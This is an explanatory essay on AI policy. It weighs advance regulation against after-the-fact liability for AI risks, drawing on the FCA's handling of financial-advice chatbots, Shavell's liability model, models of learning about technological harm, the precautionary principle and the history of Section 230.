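# Which AI Risks to Leave Without Advance Regulation, and When to Reconsider

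## What it means to leave a risk without advance regulation

Advance regulation, which legal writers call "ex ante" regulation, is law that binds people before anyone comes to harm. Examples include licences, mandatory safety tests, design standards and bans. After-the-fact ("ex post") remedies, such as damages in a lawsuit, fines, product recalls and prosecutions, follow the harm. Most everyday activity needs no licence or test, and the law deals with any harm afterwards.

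Legislatures now regularly decide whether to regulate AI risks in advance. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills introduced by US state lawmakers in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. A government can also choose forbearance, which means knowing about a risk and deciding not to write rules for it in advance. Under forbearance, people who are harmed can receive anything from full compensation to none.

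### Five arrangements for one risk

Suppose a 58-year-old man asks an AI chatbot what to do with his pension. The chatbot tells him to move all of it into one speculative fund, he does, and the fund collapses. The law could treat the company behind the chatbot in at least five ways.

| Arrangement | What the company must do before release | What can happen after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Get a regulator's permission, perhaps after tests | The regulator can fine the company or withdraw permission; the man can complain or sue |
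| Information duties only | Publish warnings, keep records, report failures | The man can sue, and the records may help him |
| Ordinary liability only | Nothing specific to AI or to financial advice | The man can sue under general law |
| Immunity | Nothing | The law blocks his suit |
| Ban | Keep the service off the market | The state can punish a company that offered it anyway |

Real systems mix these. In the UK only authorised businesses may give financial advice, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported, so the regulator approves the firm, not the software. A licensed adviser owes clients a duty of care, backed by professional indemnity insurance, and answers to a regulator if something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*. In the United States, AI tools that trade or recommend investments may similarly need registration as a broker-dealer or investment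 adviser, according to Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025). A stricter government could require tests of the model itself.

That approval requirement probably doesn't apply to the pension question. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, considers that people who ask such questions of a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude are not receiving regulated advice. They cannot go to the Financial Ombudsman, which settles complaints without a court, or to the compensation scheme that pays out when an authorised firm fails. The rules likely do cover a model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice. The same bad answer can therefore fall under the approval requirement or under ordinary liability, depending on what the company offered the system for.

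An information duty applies before harm occurs, so it is strictly a light form of advance regulation, but it leaves the activity itself free. The UK has come close to one for chatbots. In a speech on 19 October 2026, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked the makers of general-purpose tools to include clear disclaimers whenever their systems produce financial information or advice. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) adds that she set no deadline. This was a request, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

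The FCA's surveys, which EconoTimes also reported, support some such duty. In one survey, of 5,026 consumers given a scenario about investment advice from a general-purpose tool, only 40% correctly said that there was no formal route to recourse. In a smaller survey of adults who held or were considering investments, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly thought that regulation covered AI-generated financial information. People who wrongly believe they are protected will probably take less care.

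Immunity is rarer, and a legislature or court has to grant it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that some US courts have shielded gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable misuse of their products. Section 230, a US statute, protects internet platforms from many suits over what their users post. There are also bans on some AI uses, usually narrow ones. For example, some US cities forbid their own agencies to use facial recognition.

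"No advance regulation" describes only the middle column of the table. A legislature could leave that column empty and still make the company pay for every loss its chatbot causes, however careful the company had been. For some companies, that would be harsher than requiring a licence. Immunity from lawsuits empties the right-hand column. If a government grants immunity and also writes no advance rules, the man who lost his pension has neither kind of protection. Debates about AI often confuse immunity with the absence of advance rules, so a proposal to "avoid regulating" may also include immunity.

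### How liability works

Tort law governs liability for harm outside contract, and in the US and UK judges make most of it by deciding cases. Van der Merwe et al. describe American tort law, but many of their points also apply in Britain and Canada.

Negligence law already applies to AI developers by default, without any law specific to AI. Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. This duty covers anyone the activity foreseeably puts at risk, not only customers. A company that causes harm by failing to take reasonable care must pay damages. Courts decide what was reasonable by looking at precedent, expert opinion and industry practice. They treat skipping a safety practice that competitors follow as strong evidence of carelessness, and they give even more weight to breach of a safety statute.

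Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every precaution. American courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they weigh how large the danger is, how far care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is. They are reluctant to lengthen the list, and they typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's hands. Giving pension advice through a chatbot is very different from the activities on the list, so strict liability for that advice would almost certainly require a statute.

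Product liability concerns goods with defects in their manufacture, design or warnings. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe this branch of law, often called strict, as a mixture of strict liability and standards that resemble negligence, with a balance that differs from state to state. It applies to AI only if software counts as a product. In the few American decisions on this question, courts have mostly held that software doesn't count unless it is inside a physical object. Some state courts may yet decide otherwise, which would expose developers to considerably more liability.

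Whichever route he takes, the man with the pension has to prove several things.

- Harm of a kind the law compensates. This is awkward for him. The general duty of care protects bodies and property, and courts are usually slower to award damages for purely financial loss, so he may need a narrower ground, such as a contract or a relationship in which the company took responsibility for its advice.
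- Fault, or a defect in the product. Under strict liability he can skip this step.
- Causation. Perhaps he would have bought the fund anyway. If the injury was unforeseeable, or a third party misused the system in a way nobody could have expected, the claim typically fails.
- A defendant he can identify. One company may have trained the model, another adjusted it and a third put it in an app. In some cases the victim never learns that AI played a part: van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank login a criminal steals with a model's help.

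A valid legal claim may still do little to compensate people or make companies careful. Courts may take years, sometimes decades, to decide a case. If many people each lose a small sum, none of them has much reason to hire a lawyer. And a company can pay only what it has, so damages beyond that amount give it no further reason to be careful. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. This limit hardly matters when a large AI developer is liable for one lost pension, but it could matter if the developer were small or if a popular chatbot gave the same bad advice to a million people.

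### The timing problem

When a technology is new, a regulator has few users to study, no settled product and only a rough idea of which failures will do damage. Ten years later the regulator knows far more, but by then people depend on the technology, firms have built businesses around it, and a change that would once have been easy is difficult and unpopular. David Collingridge described this problem, often called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

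People seem to be forming habits around financial chatbots while the product is still changing. About 80% of the less experienced investors in the FCA's smaller survey had already used AI for help with investing. The sample was 666 people aged 18 to 40 with some interest in investment, so the figure doesn't represent the whole country. *The Mills Review*, an FCA study of AI in consumer finance, gives a broader measure, finding that around 26% trust general-purpose tools for financial advice. It also expects people to hand more decisions to AI agents that carry out transactions themselves. A rule about the wording of a chatbot's answers would do little about those agents.

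In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that early regulation can lock in early designs, because regulators have to guess where a technology is going and write that guess into law. Correcting it later is slow. American agencies face so many procedural steps when they revise a rule that they tend to put it off, a problem administrative lawyers call ossification. A government that waits may therefore find the technology entrenched, but acting early may leave it stuck with its own rule.

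Waiting also does not produce knowledge by itself. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the parties settle the great majority of viable claims before judgment, and a settlement creates no precedent. Lawsuits therefore reveal less about what goes wrong, and give courts fewer chances to work out what careful conduct looks like, than they would in theory. A regulator that intends to learn by waiting needs another source of facts, which is one reason to consider information duties even where nothing else seems justified.

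### Forbearance and neglect

Forbearance and neglect both leave a risk without a rule. Forbearance differs in that officials have identified the risk, given reasons for leaving it alone, and arranged to reconsider the decision.

The FCA's policy on AI inside the firms it supervises is a clear case of leaving a risk without advance regulation. The FCA states in its guidance, "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI", and gives reasons that others can dispute. It says that the technology moves fast and that existing frameworks deal with many of its risks. Those frameworks include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to design products that meet their customers' needs and offer fair value, and rules that hold senior managers accountable for what happens in their areas. When the Mills Review came out in July 2026, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, defended this approach in the regulator's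 response.

General-purpose chatbots are a less clear-cut case because they sit outside the perimeter, the line around the activities that the FCA regulates. Government and Parliament draw that line, so the FCA can only recommend moving it. The FCA first listed chatbots as a perimeter issue in March 2026. A minister and the FCA's chief executive meet each year to discuss such issues, and HM Treasury (2026) published the record of the fifth meeting. Mills then recommended that the FCA consider within three to six months, or by early January 2027 at the latest, whether to "secure and adapt" the perimeter. Officials have therefore named the risk, and Mills has proposed a date for reconsidering it. But in the March entry, the FCA mainly explains where the perimeter lies and promises to help consumers understand it, with little argument for keeping it there.

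In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Gareth Fatchett describes asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. He says the FCA's conclusion that users are not getting regulated advice "deserves serious scrutiny". If the models are giving regulated advice, existing rules already apply, and the FCA is failing to enforce them rather than leaving a risk without advance regulation.

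A decision can also move from one category towards the other. In 2018 the UK's competition authority recommended that the FCA supervise investment consultants, who advise pension funds and other large investors. In May 2025 the government dropped the plan because other legislation took priority, though the FCA still wants the change. The government knew about the risk, but a crowded timetable is a poor reason to leave it alone because it has no bearing on how dangerous the activity is. Reclassification means moving a risk from forbearance to advance regulation or back. For example, legislation reclassified "buy now, pay later" credit by putting it under FCA oversight from 15 July 2026.

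### Waiting for evidence or protecting first

Those who would wait think that governments are bad at predicting technology and that old, general law works better than it seems to. Dickinson holds that fraud is still fraud whatever tool the fraudster uses, that special statutes tend to favor the large companies able to shape them, and that legal change in response to new technology should be "rare, modest, and general". On this view, a court should handle the pension case, and perhaps the screen should carry a better warning.

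People who favor protection before harm occurs start from the harms that a court cannot put right. Curl and Rozenshtein, who take no side on particular policies, observe that prevention is worth more when harm is hard to reverse or arrives too fast for a response, and that learning from harm does little for the people who suffer it. Some supporters of early protection appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of full proof of harm is no reason to delay protection. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on more practical grounds. They value lawsuits as a stopgap and a supplement, but if forced to choose for the most capable AI models, they would probably choose regulation. Economists since Steven Shavell have tried to list the conditions under which each instrument works better.

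Some of the disagreement is about who bears the burden first. Developers pay to comply with advance rules and usually raise their prices to cover the expense. If the law only provides remedies after the fact, the person harmed bears the loss until a court or a settlement shifts it to someone else.

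## What theory says about waiting for harm

Economists usually begin with Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, who compared two ways of making people careful: the threat of having to pay for harm, and safety rules that apply beforehand. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), he wrote that the choice between them should depend on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run.

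### Shavell's four determinants

The person who creates a risk often knows most about it. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a mathematical companion to the article, gives the example of a man cutting down a tree in his backyard. He can see which way it leans and where his neighbour's garage stands, and no agency could know that about every tree. But sometimes the agency knows more. A firm that uses a chemical may lack the medical and epidemiological expertise to judge whether it causes cancer.

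Even a large firm can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, if the harm it causes exceeds its assets. A hotel fire or a burst dam can cost more than the owner has.

People who cause harm may also never face a lawsuit. A patient with lung cancer may not know whether to blame his workplace, medical X-rays or nothing in particular. Some injuries appear only decades later, and others are spread across so many people that no one loses enough to sue.

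Administrative costs generally favour waiting, and so does the fact that people usually know their own risks better than regulators do. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) gives the example of a restaurant that can install sprinklers for $2,000. The sprinklers cut the chance of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire would do $100,000 of harm, so they prevent $3,000 of expected harm. Checking that a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500, whether an inspector or a court does it. If an inspector visits every restaurant, enforcement costs $500 per restaurant. Under negligence law, the owner installs the sprinklers anyway to avoid an expected $4,000 in damages, and a court has to check only the 1% of restaurants that burn, at an average cost of $5 per restaurant.

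Random inspections narrow this gap without closing it. But Shavell assumes here that owners can pay and that victims sue, so the saving matters most where both are usually true. He also concludes that compliance with a regulation shouldn't protect a firm from a negligence claim, because courts examine few cases and can look at each one more closely than an inspector would.

### The model and a worked example

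In Shavell's model a firm spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra unit of spending achieves less than the one before. An accident does harm h. Society wants the lowest total of care and expected harm:

x + p(x)h

A firm that worries only about lawsuits has a different sum in mind. Call the chance that victims sue q, and the firm's assets y. The firm minimises

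x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. If victims always sue and the firm can pay in full, the two expressions are identical, and the firm takes exactly the care that society wants. Otherwise it takes too little.

A regulator can avoid both problems by making a certain level of care a condition of doing business. But in the model, the regulator knows only how harm varies across the industry, not how much each firm would cause, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the level of care that would suit a firm likely to cause average harm. Under that standard, safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little.

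Suppose that a firm spending x on care has an accident with probability p(x) = e^(−x). A firm that spends nothing is certain to have an accident, and one that spends 3 has about a 5% chance. An accident would do harm of 20 at half the firms and 180 at the other half. The right amount of care is reached when one more unit of spending prevents one unit of expected harm. For this p(x), that amount is ln h, where h is the harm an accident would do. Average harm is 100, so the regulator sets the standard at ln 100, or 4.61.

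| Policy | Care by firms with harm 20 | Care by firms with harm 180 | Expected cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, certain suit, full assets | 3.00 | 5.19 | 5.09 |
| Uniform standard of ln 100 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 5.61 |
| Liability, victims sue half the time | 2.30 | 4.50 | 5.40 |
| Liability, victims sue a fifth of the time | 1.39 | 3.58 | 7.48 |
| Liability, certain suit, assets of only 10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 12.30 |
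| Standard of ln 20 plus liability, victims sue half the time | 3.00 | 4.50 | 5.25 |
| Standard of ln 20 plus immunity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 8.00 |

Perfect liability gives the lowest possible cost, 5.09, and the uniform standard costs about 10% more. Imperfect liability still costs less than the standard unless the chance of suit drops below about 0.42. The comparison also depends on how much the firms differ in the harm they do. If they all did the same harm, a single standard would fit every one of them, and imperfect liability could not cost less.

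Low assets do far more damage than rare lawsuits in this example. Every firm with assets of 10 behaves as if it could cause harm of at most 10. For firms that could cause harm of 20, this has the same effect as victims suing half the time. Firms that could cause harm of 180 still have a one-in-ten chance of an accident, with harm eighteen times their assets, and they account for most of the 12.30. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers will sell it.

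When victims sue half the time, combining a low standard with liability does better than either alone. The standard brings the safer firms up to the right level, and the threat of lawsuits makes the dangerous firms go well beyond it. If victims sue less than about 31% of the time, the regulator does better to go back to a standard of ln 100, and liability then adds nothing.

Shavell found the same pattern in his own example, where potential harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. Without liability, the best standard requires $86.12 of care. If firms have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard alongside liability drops to $70 and affects only firms whose potential harm is below about $13,000. If they have assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard is again $86.12.

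A legislature might protect an industry from lawsuits if the industry accepts light rules. The last row of the table shows the danger of this bargain. Under the same light standard, the cost is 5.25 with liability and 8.00 without it, because the standard is strict enough only for the safer firms.

Firms in the basic model know how much harm they could do. Shavell also considers a regulator with information that the firms lack. If the danger is worse than firms believe, they take too little care even when they expect to pay for all the harm they cause, so the regulator should raise the standard. If they overestimate the danger, liability alone may make them careful enough, and it can be best to set no standard. Both versions assume that either the firms or the regulator knows the size of the danger, which may not be true of a new technology.

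### Learning about the danger

Whether waiting helps depends on how people find out if a technology is harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy whose sectors can switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming.

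A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output today exceeds the expected loss from disaster. That loss is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, multiplied by the rate at which disaster would arrive, the chance of getting stuck with the technology, and the loss from being stuck. The probability of danger is high early on, so only the sectors with the least to lose should switch then. The others should follow as it falls.

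Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming an initial 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector gets stuck. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60. The faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because its damage grows along with its capabilities, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

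Those decades come largely from the assumptions. Learning is slow under these numbers, with 20 years without a disaster reducing the 20% belief only to about 8%. The new technology also starts out no better than the old one, so early users gain almost nothing. And people learn at the same rate no matter how many sectors have adopted it. Acemoglu and Lensman say they chose this last assumption mostly for simplicity, and acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk.

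Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. In his model, people discover harm by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If the technology is harmful and society uses it at a fraction x of full scale, the harm shows up with probability x. When nothing shows up, a prior belief μ that the technology is harmful falls to

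μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + (1 − μ)]

If the initial belief in harm is 40%, seeing no harm at half scale lowers it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. Seeing no harm at a tenth of full scale lowers it only to 37.5%. At full scale it would fall to zero, which overstates how much use reveals, since real users can miss rare or slow harms for years.

A numerical example using Gans's equations shows how much depends on the way people learn. Adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also causes damage of 3 in each period if the technology is harmful. The prior probability of harm is 40%, and a payoff in the second period counts for 90% of the same payoff in the first. Without any learning, nobody should adopt, because the expected damage of 1.2 per period exceeds the benefit.

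| How people learn | Can they undo adoption? | Best policy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Yes | Adopt fully at once, withdraw if harm appears | 0.34 |
| By using the technology | No | Don't adopt | 0 |
| From laboratory tests | Either | Wait one period, adopt if the tests find nothing | 0.18 |

In the top row, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but learns whether the technology is harmful. There is a 60% chance that it is harmless and society can keep using it, which makes the second period's expected benefit worth 0.54 today. If adoption is permanent, the same experiment has an expected loss of 0.38, because society can't stop the damage it discovers. Smaller trials lose less but still aren't worthwhile with these numbers. Gans finds that a limited trial can be worthwhile even when adoption is permanent, if the planner is only slightly pessimistic.

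In the laboratory row, tests have an even chance of finding harm if it exists. A clean result lowers the chance of harm from 40% to 25%, and adoption then becomes worthwhile. The 0.18 is an option value, which is what society gains by keeping its choice open until better information arrives. Waiting produced this gain only because the tests ran in the meantime. Without them, the planner would face the same 40% chance a period later.

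The disagreement is partly about facts, which differ from one use of AI to another. Gans thinks laboratory learning works well where test conditions resemble real ones, as with drugs and building codes, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology, as with generative AI in education. Acemoglu and Lensman say it may be impossible to remove chatbots from schools once students and teachers rely on them. If both are right, schools are a hard case, because the harm appears only in use and the use is difficult to reverse. Trying the technology in a limited number of schools would be a sensible compromise, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest studying such experiments. They propose a regulatory sandbox that lets low-damage sectors choose freely whether to adopt the technology while high-damage sectors wait until a fixed date.

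### Does learning by use favour liability?

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares four legal instruments for cases where use reveals harm: a ban on research, a ban on adoption, a tax on adoption, and liability for harm that occurs. Liability does at least as well as the tax, and the tax does at least as well as the ban on adoption. The research ban ranks last. Under liability, companies that expect to pay for harm take account of dangers that nobody has yet confirmed, and the amount they pay depends on the actual harm.

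This ranking depends on Gans's assumptions. In the comparison, he lets the government tax or ban a technology only after evidence shows that it is harmful. When he instead lets the government tax expected harm before it is proven, the tax can achieve the best possible result under certain conditions. He also assumes a liability system that works better than most real ones. Whenever harm occurs, someone pays for it, up to the value the technology produced, so the chance of suit is 1 in Shavell's terms. The developer and the adopter both contribute, whereas a court might hold only one of them liable. Gans also accepts that the case for a ban becomes stronger if the harm is so large that no likely improvement in the technology could outweigh it.

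Liability, like overly strict rules, can discourage useful work. A company afraid of large damages may abandon a product that would have helped people. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

Another objection to learning by use is that harm may spread before anyone can respond. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI to other systems with many interacting parts, such as financial markets and epidemics. Closing a border does the most good early in an epidemic, before the disease has spread widely, but that is when officials know least about it. Similarly, a flaw in one widely used AI model could appear in thousands of products at once.

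In Gans's reversible case, discovering harm is enough to stop it. Kolt and colleagues give a reason to doubt this for tightly connected systems, and they recommend that regulators have the resources to act early and change course. The epidemic is only an analogy, and it doesn't show which AI systems behave like one. Kolt and colleagues expect less severe risks from systems that operate in closed or weakly connected settings.

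### Irreversible harm

Every loss is permanent in some sense, because time passes, so "irreversible" needs a narrower definition. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes two meanings. In the first, a decision is irreversible if it closes off choices that people might want later. A school system that can no longer teach without chatbots has lost flexibility in this way, even if nobody has been hurt yet. In the second, a loss is irreversible if nothing can replace what was lost, as when a species goes extinct. Losing money to a chatbot's bad advice is not irreversible in this second sense, because the money can be repaid.

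For the first kind, when regulators don't know how likely or how large the harm is, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends paying for an option to prevent it later. Sunstein (2005) recounts in a book review that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner made a similar argument about climate change: modest emission cuts now would make it cheaper to stop warming later.

A government that waits to regulate may be preserving its freedom to choose, since rules too can be hard to undo.

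### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions, so people who argue for it can be defending different things. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible threats. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, is stronger. It drops the requirement that the threat be serious or irreversible, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the potentially harmful activity.

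Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, borrows a finer classification from the legal scholar Richard Stewart:

- Uncertainty about a substantial risk shouldn't rule out regulation.
- Regulation should keep the activity some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- People whose activity might do substantial harm should use the best available technology, unless they can show that the risk is negligible.
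- Governments should prohibit an activity that might do substantial harm, unless its supporters can show that the risk is negligible.

Sunstein regards the weak version of the precautionary principle as a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand proof of harm before accepting any rule. He suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify research, stronger evidence disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. Someone who prefers to wait before regulating could accept most of this.

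Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation creates risks too, so a principle that forbids every action with a small chance of serious harm would forbid the regulation along with the activity. Banning the insecticide DDT protects birds but can take away what appears to be the most effective tool against malaria in poor countries. Substitutes for asbestos carry dangers of their own. In the 2005 review, Sunstein adds that expensive rules make people poorer, which may harm their health. He cites estimates of one death for every $7 million spent and one for every $15 million, though he says that both the effect and its causes are open to reasonable dispute.

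Sunstein argues that people rarely notice this because they look at one risk at a time. They also feel losses more keenly than gains they never had, and they worry about dangers that come easily to mind. These tendencies are reasons to examine precautionary arguments carefully, but they don't show that any particular precaution is mistaken.

Defenders of precaution reply that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of offshore oil. Drilling and nuclear power both carry real dangers, but if the alternative to drilling is saving energy, drilling risks catastrophe while saving energy carries no appreciable risk. Sachs (2011) defends the strong precautionary principle by arguing that it can give practical guidance, for example on how to improve American chemical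 regulation, which he considers too weak.

This reply refutes the claim that precaution is always incoherent. It doesn't justify a general rule that the innovator must prove safety, because somebody still has to compare the alternatives in each case. An AI system that screens for cancer could miss tumours, but keeping it out of hospitals could leave other tumours undetected, so a cautious regulator has to consider both risks.

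### Sunstein's exception for catastrophe

Sunstein nonetheless supports special precautions against the worst outcomes, and *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians delay action when the costs come now and the benefits arrive in the distant future. The third reason is the difference between risk, where one can assign probabilities to outcomes, and uncertainty, where one can't.

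A one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths has an expected toll of one life, and Sunstein thinks it deserves extremely serious attention. Cost-benefit analysis of such risks is troublesome, though, because it needs a probability, and the result can depend on a guess. Posner estimated that a powerful particle accelerator would have a net benefit of $400 million if it posed no danger. But there was a remote chance that it would destroy the Earth, and when he guessed that chance at one in 10 million, the result was a net loss of $100 million. Had he guessed one in 100 million, the accelerator would again have had a net benefit.

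The exception also answers part of Sunstein's own objection. He observes in a footnote to the 2005 review that a precaution against human extinction is unlikely to carry an equally serious risk. That is true only if the precaution would reduce the threat and wouldn't create another of the same size.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies this reasoning to international law. It argues that the precautionary principle and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely that is. This claim is contestable, since lawyers have long disagreed about whether the principle binds states. Even if it does, states would still have to decide whether to require tests, licences or a halt, each of which has different drawbacks.

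### What to find out about a risk

These theories identify ten variables to look for. A strong score on one may not make up for a very poor score on another. In the worked example, even when a lawsuit was certain, it was little use against a firm with assets of 10.

| Variable | Waiting is safer if | Acting first is safer if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Firms understand their own risks better than an agency could | The agency knows more, or firms underestimate the danger |
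| Variation | Firms differ so much that one standard would fit badly | Firms pose similar risks |
| Assets | Firms could pay for the worst plausible harm | The harm could exceed what they own |
| Chance of suit | Victims can identify the cause and have enough at stake to sue | Harm is hidden, delayed or thinly spread |
| Cost of checking | Inspection is expensive and accidents are rare | Inspection is cheap |
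| Way of learning | Harm appears only in real use | Tests can find it beforehand |
| Reversibility | People can stop using the technology | They would be stuck with it |
| Spread | Failures stay local | One failure can set off many others |
| Worst case | The loss is limited | The loss could be catastrophic |
| Risks of the rule itself | Regulation would remove large benefits or push people towards something worse | Safe alternatives exist |

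## Internet platforms and protection from lawsuits

In the 1990s the United States wrote few advance rules for online businesses and protected them from many lawsuits over what their users posted. Supporters of light rules for AI often point to the industry that grew up afterwards, and their opponents point to the harm. For user posts, though, this history is mostly evidence of what happens when companies face neither advance rules nor lawsuits, which few people who prefer after-the-fact remedies are proposing.

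### The decisions of 1996 and 1997

Under American defamation law, a newspaper that prints a false accusation can traditionally be liable as its publisher, while a bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was selling. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop because it hadn't reviewed the newsletter at issue before it went online. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court treated a rival service as a publisher after an anonymous user accused a brokerage of fraud. Prodigy removed offensive posts and advertised itself as suitable for families, which the court took as evidence of editorial control.

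A service could therefore lower its legal risk by not moderating. *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a decision by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes this as "a perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content".

Congress responded with Section 230 in February 1996. Its heading in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, reflects that purpose. The central sentence forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Another clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply. Victims can also still sue the author of a post if they can find out who it is.

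The statute didn't say whether a service is liable for a defamatory post that it knows about and leaves up. Kenneth Zeran's case settled the question. In 1995 somebody posted messages on America Online (AOL) that offered T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Zeran's first name and phone number. The Digital Media Law Project recounts that he received death threats, and that similar messages kept appearing for weeks after he complained. Zeran argued that AOL was liable once it had notice. Judge Wilkinson, writing for a federal appeals court in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), rejected the argument. He reasoned that if every complaint could lead to a lawsuit, a service would find it safest to delete whatever anyone complained about. The ruling protected online services from the kind of liability that bookshops face as well as the kind that newspapers face. FindLaw's *Zeran v.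 AOL* calls this rule wrong, and objects that Wilkinson went well beyond the statute and its legislative history when he found a broad aim of promoting free speech. Other courts nevertheless followed his reading.

Meanwhile, the executive branch was deciding against advance rules. In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said that the private sector should lead and that knowing "when not to act" was at least as important as knowing when to act. President Clinton directed federal agencies to follow its principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). The law firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997) reports that Ira Magaziner, the adviser who led the work, called the Framework a commitment by government not to act. The administration had considered having government lead.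 Simon recalls that Al Gore, as vice president-elect in 1992, wanted the federal government to build the new high-capacity networks and hand them to industry later.

The Framework called for government restraint, and on its own it would have left most online harm to existing law. Section 230 instead granted immunity, which in Shavell's terms cut the chance of a successful suit over user posts to nearly zero. It may still have made some services more careful than they would have been under the Prodigy ruling, which penalised them for trying to screen posts. The Zeran ruling is harder to defend on that ground, because it protected services that knew about the harm as well as those that were looking for it.

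### Europe's conditional protection

The European Union chose a middle course in its E-Commerce Directive of 2000. A company that hosted other people's content was not liable for illegal material it didn't know about. Once it knew, it had to remove the material quickly or lose its protection. In a claim for damages, a company could also lose protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. The Directive barred governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users posted. Under the Directive, Zeran might have had a claim against AOL after his first complaint, if national law treated the posts as unlawful.

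Wilkinson's worry about excessive deletion applies to the European rule, and copyright offers some evidence for it, since American copyright law also depends on notices. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, 2016) examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them automated, and found that nearly 30% were of questionable validity. Copyright owners send requests in bulk, so the share could be quite different for complaints from people like Zeran.

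### Evidence for the benefits

The argument for protecting platforms from lawsuits usually compares the United States with Europe and Asia. Anupam Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, credits American law, including Section 230, with letting internet companies grow in ways that stricter rules in Europe and Asia discouraged. Techdirt's *intermediary liability* page approvingly quotes an Economist column that blames decades of over-regulation for Europe's dependence on American technology.

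This comparison can't isolate the effect of Section 230, because the United States also had far more venture capital and a large market with one main language. Amazon and eBay started before Congress passed the law. European hosts also had substantial protection, at least from 2000, and the two systems differed mainly in what happened after a complaint. If Europe's problem was the overall burden of its regulation, that supports something like the 1997 Framework rather than immunity.

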